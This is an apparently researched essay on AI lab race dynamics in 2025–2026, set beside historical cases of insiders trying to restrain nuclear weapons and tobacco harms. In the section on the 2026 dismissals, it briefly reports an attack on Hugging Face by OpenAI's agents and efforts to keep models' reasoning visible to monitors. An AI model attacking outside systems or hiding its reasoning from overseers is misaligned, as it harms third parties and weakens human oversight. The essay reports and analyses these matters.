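OpenAI also slowed down after its own failures. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks, and in late September it said it was pausing work in which its most capable models used tools. On 28 September it halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These decisions show that a leading company will stop for a danger it has seen in its own systems, but they are weaker evidence that it will stop because a rival sets a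 good example.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's models had done in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A company trying only to win would have avoided this. He proposed that companies use such measurements to set common limits on how far they go, and that they not cross a limit until researchers had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He didn't name a first limit or a date, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

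The measurement is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. A model reads text it hasn't seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower figure means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the main figures:

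- GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.
- A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics.
- OpenAI expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) adds that Pachocki doesn't know what they will be.

If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 about 47%. These gains seem modest for such a difference in ability, which makes it hard to choose a safe limit in advance. OpenAI also measured the losses on its own private code, so another company's results wouldn't be directly comparable.

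A limit on pretraining loss could also miss much of what makes models more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that the figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by training models further after pretraining and teaching them to reason. A limit just below GPT-4's loss might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

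Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. In the 2013 model, this kind of knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because a company that knows it is behind may cut corners to catch up. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, and real companies can't keep to a common limit unless they can measure each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make trust harder to build. When OpenAI made its proposal, no other developer had publicly agreed to it.

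### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most in any such sale. Eleven days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, in order to slow down. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

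Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. The company had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

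He considers six weeks a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is small compared with the extra year or two he hoped for in September. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year before. The company delayed only one stage of one model, but even if it had stopped all its work for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

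The delay is still evidence against the argument that a company in a close race would lose too much by slowing down alone. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up its unconditional promise to pause, partly because its rivals might not follow. It then delayed a training run without waiting for them. Investors didn't seem to mind, as its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is poor evidence of how they would react to a longer delay, especially one that let a rival take the lead. The company's market value had already fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

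### Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues

Four days before Amodei's second essay, Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, argued in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company's concern for safety itself speeds up the race. Zarkesh describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, later leading a team that built tools for researchers, and resigning about three months before writing the letter. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's leaders and staff sincerely want to do good, and thinks this is part of the problem.

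The argument starts from Anthropic's belief that it would handle powerful AI better than its competitors. If so, keeping Anthropic ahead helps the world, and staff can justify weakening a safety rule that might make the company fall behind. Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research on making AI more capable, then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see advancing towards AI that improves itself as desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by how good the reasons had to be before the company would risk its lead.

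The same belief gives the staff a reason to think badly of other companies. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead. If its staff decided that Altman and OpenAI were fairly responsible, they would find it harder to defend what they were doing. Zarkesh thinks this is especially painful for people who chose the job to do good. Zarkesh fully recognised the effect on their own thinking only after leaving. In the 2013 model's terms, a company that enters the race to reduce its danger may end up increasing enmity.

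Zarkesh blames Anthropic for advancing the frontier, for pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and for helping Chinese developers, who trained their models on the output of Anthropic's models. The letter also says that the company's hostility towards competitors and China has made agreements harder to reach. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit too, including for the outside evaluators and the delayed training run. But the letter doesn't estimate what the other companies would have done without Anthropic, so it can't show whether the company has sped up the race overall.

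Amodei's second essay contains the best reply to Zarkesh, although he doesn't present it as one. He says that a race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He gives recruitment as an example. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. For this to work, Anthropic's rivals must want the same staff and customers, but Anthropic doesn't have to think badly of them.

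Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says that the leading company can also do more to raise its rivals' standards. He admits mistakes, but believes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that the results support its strategy. Mowshowitz doesn't think the leader's extra influence is worth the extra speed, since Amodei himself says that a company can set a good example from second place. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's safeguards fall far short of what superintelligence would need, so rivals who copied them would still be in danger.

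Anthropic could answer Zarkesh's charge of distrust most convincingly by accepting a common limit that hurts it more than OpenAI. Zarkesh expects this to be difficult because every limit will favour some companies and face reasonable objections. OpenAI may have proposed a limit based on pretraining loss partly because it expects to do well under that rule. If Anthropic rejects the proposal, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it has found a real flaw or is protecting its lead, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic may struggle to tell too.

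## Whether insiders kept their influence: weapons, science advice and tobacco

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic and its safety-minded staff have changed each other. Older cases are easier to judge, because historians can read memos from the time. In the United States, scientists who feared nuclear weapons helped build them and then advised presidents about them, and cancer researchers worked with tobacco companies on a safer cigarette.

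### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had fled Germany, agreed to work at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to the highest level of government if no other country got one first. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, he tried to do so.

James Franck, Donald Hughes and five colleagues, including Leo Szilard, argued in *The Franck Report* (1945) that other countries could build atomic bombs within a few years, so America's safety would depend on an agreement to control them. If the United States used its secretly built bomb without warning, they wrote, it would struggle to win the trust that an agreement needed. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the allied nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was hopeless,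 they argued, the United States should still delay revealing that the bomb worked and build up its lead, because the arms race would start in earnest once the world knew.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told him falsely that Stimson was out of town, and Franck had to leave it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended on 1 June using the bomb on Japan without warning. Historians aren't certain that Stimson ever saw the report.

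Four scientists who advised that committee did consider the idea: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, who had built the first reactor. They answered on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, they also disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems, although they had just given advice on one. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, point out that Franck's group wanted a demonstration to impress the allies and prevent an arms race, whereas the panel considered whether one would impress Japan. The panel did recommend telling the Soviet Union and other allies about the bomb before it was used and inviting their suggestions. In July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of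 unusual destructive force.

Szilard had meanwhile tried a petition. His first version, reprinted in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the war at all, and 59 people in Chicago signed it. He then softened it to attract more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Seventy people in Chicago signed this version, eleven more than the first.

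General Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, and it reached him by way of Compton. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves didn't send it to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. The physicist Edward Teller had planned to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business exerting such political pressure. After the war Groves looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard but found none. Many of the less famous signers couldn't get the security clearances they needed for further weapons work.

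Neither document seems to have had any effect on the decision to bomb Japan. The scientists who did have access to the officials making the decision largely agreed with them, so we can't tell whether Franck would have achieved more by meeting Stimson. The dissenters had more success after the bomb became public. In 1945 and 1946, scientists from the project lobbied Congress openly against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead.

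### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The new commission gave scientists the formal role that Franck had lacked. Oppenheimer chaired its General Advisory Committee, whose members included Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi. After the first Soviet atomic test, the commission asked the committee whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion.

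None of the eight General Advisory Committee members at the 1949 meeting supported the effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, though the committee gave a concerted programme a better than even chance of producing one within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, with no upper limit except what a plane or ship could carry. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, because using it would mean deciding to slaughter vast numbers of civilians. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

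The same report also recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and urgent studies of how to produce more material for bombs, so these were not the views of pacifists.

Most of the commissioners opposed the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners told the president that the question "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission", according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On 31 January 1950 Truman discussed it for about seven minutes with three senior officials, including the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who had doubts. Truman announced the same day that the United States would go ahead. He ordered the scientific committee not to discuss its reasons, so the best-informed opponents of the weapon couldn't explain their objections to the public.

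Truman may not have lost much by ignoring the proposed pledge. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that his government would never have considered such an agreement (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005, *Hans in War and Peace*).

### Hans Bethe at Los Alamos

Hans Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war. In October 1949 Teller asked him to come back and work on the hydrogen bomb, and he refused. He no longer worked for the government, so he could object in public. The following spring, he argued in *Scientific American* that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy the liberties it was meant to defend. The Atomic Energy Commission objected to some technical passages and had 3,000 copies of the magazine burned.

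Bethe joined the programme that summer. He hoped to show that nobody could build the weapon, which would have protected Americans and Russians alike. Bethe, in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, called this his main motive. For several months the plan seemed to be working. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed that Teller's original design would probably fail. (In an interview on Web of Stories, Teller recalled Fermi saying that he hoped the bomb wouldn't work and that he would not work on it.)

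In early 1951, Teller and Ulam thought of a design that would probably work. Bethe had opposed the bomb, but he expected the Russians to think of the design too and now wanted the United States to have the bomb first. At a meeting in Princeton that June, he explained the design to Oppenheimer's committee. He said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)* that Teller had expected Oppenheimer and Rabi to find it more convincing coming from Bethe.

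The committee quickly accepted the hydrogen bomb design and may not have needed much persuading. Oppenheimer later said the design was "technically so sweet" that there was nothing to argue about. The committee's moral objections of 1949 seem to have lost much of their force by the time it accepted the design. Bethe then led the theoretical work on the weapon, which the United States tested on 1 November 1952.

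In 1954 he wrote a history of the project, but the government kept it classified until shortly before 1982, when he published it as *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*. In its closing pages, which the Federation of American Scientists has reprinted, he called the hydrogen bomb a calamity and said the United States should first have explored an agreement with the Soviet Union. He had cooperated because he thought that anyone in a race must try to win it, but he added that "one can try to forestall the race itself."

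Bethe later gave a more personal account, which Garwin and von Hippel's *In Memoriam* quotes from a book by the historian Silvan Schweber. He said that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that at Los Alamos he "might still be a force for disarmament". He said this had seemed logical, but added, "sometimes I wish I were more consistent an idealist." In 1995, aged 88, he called on scientists everywhere to stop developing nuclear weapons.

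Bethe doesn't appear to have slowed the hydrogen bomb down while he worked on it. His plan had depended on the weapon being impossible, and he had no plan for limiting it if it proved possible. In 1982 he said that Truman probably had to develop the bomb but could have done so without testing it, since other countries would notice a test and neither side could trust an untested design. Someone in the government, perhaps the science administrator Vannevar Bush, had proposed delaying the 1952 test. Bethe admitted in an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that he hadn't realised at the time how good the idea was.

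### The president's scientists and the test ban

Bethe did become a force for disarmament, but as an adviser in Washington. President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its members included Bethe and Rabi, as well as George Kistiakowsky, who had run the explosives work at wartime Los Alamos, and Herbert York, the first director of America's second weapons laboratory.

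Working on weapons gave these insiders standing that few other critics of testing had. Teller and Lawrence had told Eisenhower that summer that more tests would lead to "clean" bombs with little radioactive fallout, and a president without scientific training couldn't easily contradict them. Bethe could, because he had helped design the weapons and was cleared to see the test results, and nobody could plausibly say he didn't understand what would be lost under a ban.

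At Bethe's suggestion, the government set up a panel under him to study whether a test ban would benefit the United States and whether anyone could check that countries were obeying it. The panel produced the first design for a monitoring system, which led to a conference in Geneva in 1958. American, British and Soviet experts there agreed that 180 seismic stations could detect underground explosions above five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The three governments stopped testing late that year, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

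Teller and his colleagues then found that a country could cheat on a complete test ban by setting off a bomb inside a huge underground cavity, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 70. Bethe was sceptical, but his own analysis convinced him that the method would work in principle, and this badly damaged the case for a complete ban. The United States now wanted more inspections on Soviet soil than the Soviet Union would allow, so the treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground.

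This is the best historical case for joining. Scientists who had built the weapons gave a president the technical grounds for limiting them, and their work led to a treaty that greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But Garwin and Gottfried, who both worked with Bethe on arms control, judge that the treaty did little to slow the arms race, because testing continued underground.

Outside campaigners also helped the advisers. Public anger had grown since 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. (He had turned down a job at Los Alamos during the war, though apparently for family reasons.) Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, became more eager for an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis. Neither the campaigners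 nor the advisers seem likely to have succeeded alone, because the campaigners made testing a political problem and the advisers worked out what could be verified under a treaty.

### How the committee ended

The committee's advice on missile defence had less effect until some of its members took it to the public. Its experts found that an enemy could cheaply defeat each proposed system, for example by adding decoys to its missiles. In 1967 President Johnson, under political pressure, ordered one anyway. Bethe and Richard Garwin, another government adviser who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, published the argument against it in *Scientific American* in March 1968, after a security review.

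They were lucky in their timing. The army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of several large cities, whose residents were horrified, and Congress began to listen to critics. A 1972 treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each. Ten years later, Bethe said missile defence was the only important weapon the United States had decided not to build. His panel had also opposed putting several warheads on one missile, but it hadn't made its paper very strong because it was concentrating on missile defence, and the military built multiple-warhead missiles.

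President Nixon supported missile defence and a supersonic airliner. Several former members of the committee testified against his missile defence plans in 1969. Garwin, then a current member, had led a review of the airliner for the White House, which kept his critical report secret. He testified against the plane in 1970 without using the report, and Congress stopped funding it the following year. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after his re-election. His staff regarded public dissent by advisers as disloyal, though he also had other reasons to distrust academic scientists, many of whom opposed the Vietnam War.

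Members suffered little for speaking out, since most had secure jobs in universities or industry, but it was probably one reason later presidents had no independent committee. Advisers in this position can keep their access by staying quiet, but they risk becoming the predictable doubters Hirschman described. If they speak out, they may lose that access. On missile defence and the airliner, speaking out achieved more than staying quiet.

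### The less hazardous cigarette

By the mid-1960s American health officials knew that smoking caused lung cancer, but about four in ten adults smoked and many seemed unlikely to stop. In 1968 the National Cancer Institute, a government research agency, began working with tobacco company scientists on a less hazardous cigarette, and the work lasted until the late 1970s. The epidemiologist Mark Parascandola tells its history in *Lessons from the History of Tobacco Harm Reduction* (2005).

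The institute had sensible reasons to cooperate. The companies knew how to make cigarettes, and a safer one would save lives only if they sold it. The industry's scientists were formally joining a government programme, but the work also involved government scientists in designing cigarettes, and the companies kept control of what went on sale.

The researchers made several sets of experimental cigarettes and painted the tar from them on the skin of mice to see which produced fewer tumours. To compare cigarettes on the market, officials used a smoking machine that took one two-second puff a minute. Measured this way, the average tar yield fell by about two-thirds between the 1950s and the 1990s.

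People smoke differently from the machine. They want a certain amount of nicotine, so with a weaker cigarette they take bigger puffs, smoke more, or cover the tiny holes that let air into the filter. If a smoker switches from a cigarette rated at 18 milligrams of tar to one rated at 6, but draws on it hard enough to take in 15, the rating falls by two-thirds but the tar taken in per cigarette falls by only a sixth. If the smoker also smokes 24 a day instead of 20, the total intake doesn't fall at all.

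Gio Gori, who ran the programme, went further than most of his colleagues. In 1978 he and Cornelius Lynch argued in a medical journal that people could smoke limited numbers of some low-tar cigarettes without a detectable increase in their risk of death. They started from old studies of people who smoked very little, and used the machine's ratings to work out how many of the newer cigarettes would deliver the same dose. Senior health officials replied that no cigarette was safe, and the institute wound the programme down. Gori left in 1980 and later worked as a consultant to the tobacco industry. This looks like absorption, although he may have kept the views he already held.

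A 2001 National Cancer Institute review found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. It also found that many smokers who might otherwise have quit had switched to low-tar brands because they were worried about their health. The programme's research supported the belief that cigarettes with lower machine-measured tar were less dangerous, though the programme did not cause all of this, since companies had been advertising filters and low tar since the 1950s.

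The companies had better information than the institute. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had known for decades that smokers compensate for weaker cigarettes, yet had advertised low-tar brands as healthier. Some independent researchers were publishing evidence of compensation by the 1970s, so the institute could have paid more attention to it. Its programme focused on the cigarette itself, and it knew much less about how people smoked.

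### Who decided, who could speak and who could leave

| Insiders | Who held the decision | Could they object in public? | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | Truman | No, the whole project was secret | Uncertain, and they couldn't have explained why they left |
| Hydrogen bomb advisers, 1949 | Truman | Not after his order | Low, as they were part-time |
| Bethe on the hydrogen bomb, 1950–52 | Truman | Freely before he joined, much less afterwards | Low, as he was a professor at Cornell |
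| President's Science Advisory Committee | The president, and Congress for money | Yes, within secrecy rules, at some risk to the committee | Low |
| Cancer institute scientists | The tobacco companies | Yes | Moderate |

None of these insiders had the power to decide. They were most effective when someone else with power could act on their advice, as Congress could by refusing to pay for missile defence. In 1949 the hydrogen bomb's opponents had better credentials than almost anyone, but they were allowed to persuade only Truman, who could turn to Teller for a different opinion. Eisenhower was already interested in a test ban, and his advisers mainly helped him pursue it.

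Dissent could also harm an insider much more than resigning would. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing. The hearing examined his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as well as his past Communist associations, and other advisers almost certainly saw the outcome as a warning.

Being able to leave didn't help much if the insider no longer wanted to. Bethe could have gone back to Cornell in 1951, but by then he believed that the United States had to win. The cancer researchers could speak out or leave, but had little reason to do either while the tar figures kept falling. If Ana takes the containment job, she should find out who besides the director could stop an experiment, and whether she may talk to them. She will also need a way to measure the danger without relying on the laboratory.

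## Whether insiders kept their influence: AI companies

The scientists who advised on bombs and cigarettes could argue, but other people made the decisions. When they were founded, OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to avoid this by giving some power to people who were supposed to put the mission ahead of profits. Their staff also had an advantage over the physicists at Los Alamos, because they could resign, explain why in public and join a rival.

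### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI created a company in 2019 to attract investors, and the board of the original nonprofit kept control of it. Microsoft invested billions of dollars but got no say in governing the company, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them.

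The four directors explained little at the time about why they had fired Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later reporting. Altman had allegedly misled one director about whether another wanted Helen Toner, also a director, off the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four, had reportedly compiled a list of 20 occasions when he thought Altman had misled executives. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

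About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. Their threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, since employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him, Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. An outside investigation concluded the following March that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

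A group of insiders had the legal power to decide, used it, and lost anyway, because the company was worth little without people willing to work there. The staff used Hirschman's threat of exit very effectively, but against the directors. This is a problem for Alexander's idea of a union, since most employees of an AI company may want the company to grow. The directors might have kept more support if they had published their reasons, so their defeat doesn't show that such a board must lose. But few of the people most worried about safety backed them openly. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo apparently didn't sign the letter, but Leike did call on the board to resign.

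### The Superalignment team

Leike and Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023. The team would try to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The team published its first main result that December, a useful piece of research funded by a commercial company. Its researchers wanted to know whether humans could supervise a system that outperformed them, so they tested a similar case by using a weak model to train a stronger one. The stronger model did better than the weak one, but usually not as well as it would have done if trained on correct answers.

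By May 2024 both leaders had resigned. Leike complained that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, from several unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI closed the team ten months after announcing it and said it was spreading the work across other research groups. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI.

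The promise had no yearly schedule, and nobody outside OpenAI could check how much computing power the team was getting. OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year and still said it would deliver the rest by 2027. A team that has to ask product managers for computing power each month is in much the same position as the cancer institute's scientists, who could study cigarettes but not decide which ones went on sale.

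### Exit agreements and the change of form

Insiders had more success a few days later. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't take their shares and released most of them from the promise.

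This was a clear success, and it required people both inside and outside the company. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the agreement, which left him free to discuss its terms. Other former employees supplied documents, and a journalist published them while the resignations of Leike and Sutskever were still in the news.

The fight over OpenAI's legal form lasted much longer. In December 2024 the company proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would hold shares but give up control. Former employees objected in open letters and in a court brief, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, began negotiating with OpenAI. In May 2025 the company said the nonprofit would stay in charge. It completed the restructuring in October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's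 directors. Delaware's conditions also gave the foundation's safety committee the power to stop a release.

The critics therefore preserved a safeguard that OpenAI had planned to remove, but it may be weak, because almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed its nonprofit roots, and sought a court order to stop the change. OpenAI replied that he had supported its commercial plans and now ran a competitor. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the change while the case went on. OpenAI completed it, and by September 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

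### Three dismissals in 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had helped lead a 2025 paper asking developers to keep such checks possible. In the summer of 2026 they learned of efforts to build models that would reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which Balesni discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He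 says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

OpenAI had allowed METR, a testing group, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and had argued inside the company for giving it more access. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

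On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the report. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called them to separate meetings, all at two o'clock, and dismissed them.

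OpenAI's research leaders said that the three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust", which they didn't describe. They also denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints their statement in full. A spokeswoman added that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

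The researchers deny leaking anything and say that OpenAI gave no written reasons for firing them. Korbak wrote in a post that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Wang says she was told that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had access to it for recruiting, had asked the company to remove that access, and says she reported herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni thinks the company dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

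Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the evidence OpenAI says it has. The company may have been investigating a real leak and also been glad to lose three persistent critics. It had dismissed two members of its Superalignment team for alleged leaks in April 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers.

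Whoever is right, the dismissals make the job harder for future safety researchers in Korbak's position. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. A safety researcher who has to deal with outside evaluators needs to know in advance what counts as a breach, but the three say the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written while they worked on it.

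They had also achieved a good deal before they left. OpenAI let METR in for a limited inquiry, and METR publicly reported how many agents had taken part in the attack. After the dismissals, OpenAI agreed with the researchers that keeping models' reasoning visible would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. It also said it had run a trial in which METR and Redwood staff worked inside the company. METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings METR could share.

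### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, designed a different safeguard. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of the directors and, over time, a majority. The trustees are supposed to have experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Their early choices for the board included Jay Kreps, who runs a data software company, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

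The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to choose directors who were willing to, which takes time. The delay might avoid a crisis like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, but it also gives managers and investors longer to resist. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The trustees' influence may consist of choosing directors who ask better questions. They meet in private, and nobody outside can tell whether they would act if Anthropic's leaders wanted to take a serious risk for money. If they did act, they would need the staff's support, as OpenAI's directors found out. They would probably start with more sympathy than OpenAI's directors had, because many Anthropic employees joined out of fear of the technology.

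### Limits on military use

Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military, including for classified work, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without any human involvement. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, so early in 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether to keep these two promises even if doing so hurt the company. Amodei refused to drop the limits.

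On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. The US government had normally reserved such measures for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. A judge in California blocked the measures in March while the case continued, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related order.

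OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the ban. After complaints from users and some of its own employees, it added wording against domestic surveillance to the agreement a few days later, and Altman conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic.

A supplier can therefore keep limits on its own product if its leaders are willing to lose the customer. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, and the dispute didn't stop it from making the largest sale of shares in history nine months later. But Anthropic couldn't decide what the military did with other companies' models. Its refusal affected those uses mainly by drawing attention to OpenAI's terms, which OpenAI then tightened. The decision was also Amodei's, so it is better evidence about safety-minded founders who still run their companies than about employees trying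 to change a chief executive's mind.

In June the government also forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The suspension probably affected what Anthropic asked Congress for next.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Carlsmith had counted support for regulation among the main benefits of a company like Anthropic. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Many people who had hoped for strong laws were appalled.

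Anthropic's draft bill would make large developers test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

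Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, called the draft "really wrong-headed". He pointed out that to get a stop order, the government would have to prove that no milder measure would work, and that the order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. He wasn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would count as imminent. The draft would also override state laws on safety plans, independent evaluation and incident reports. It seemed meant to stop states from halting a dangerous model themselves, though a drafting error left that clause unconnected to the rest. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless there was a strong federal law.

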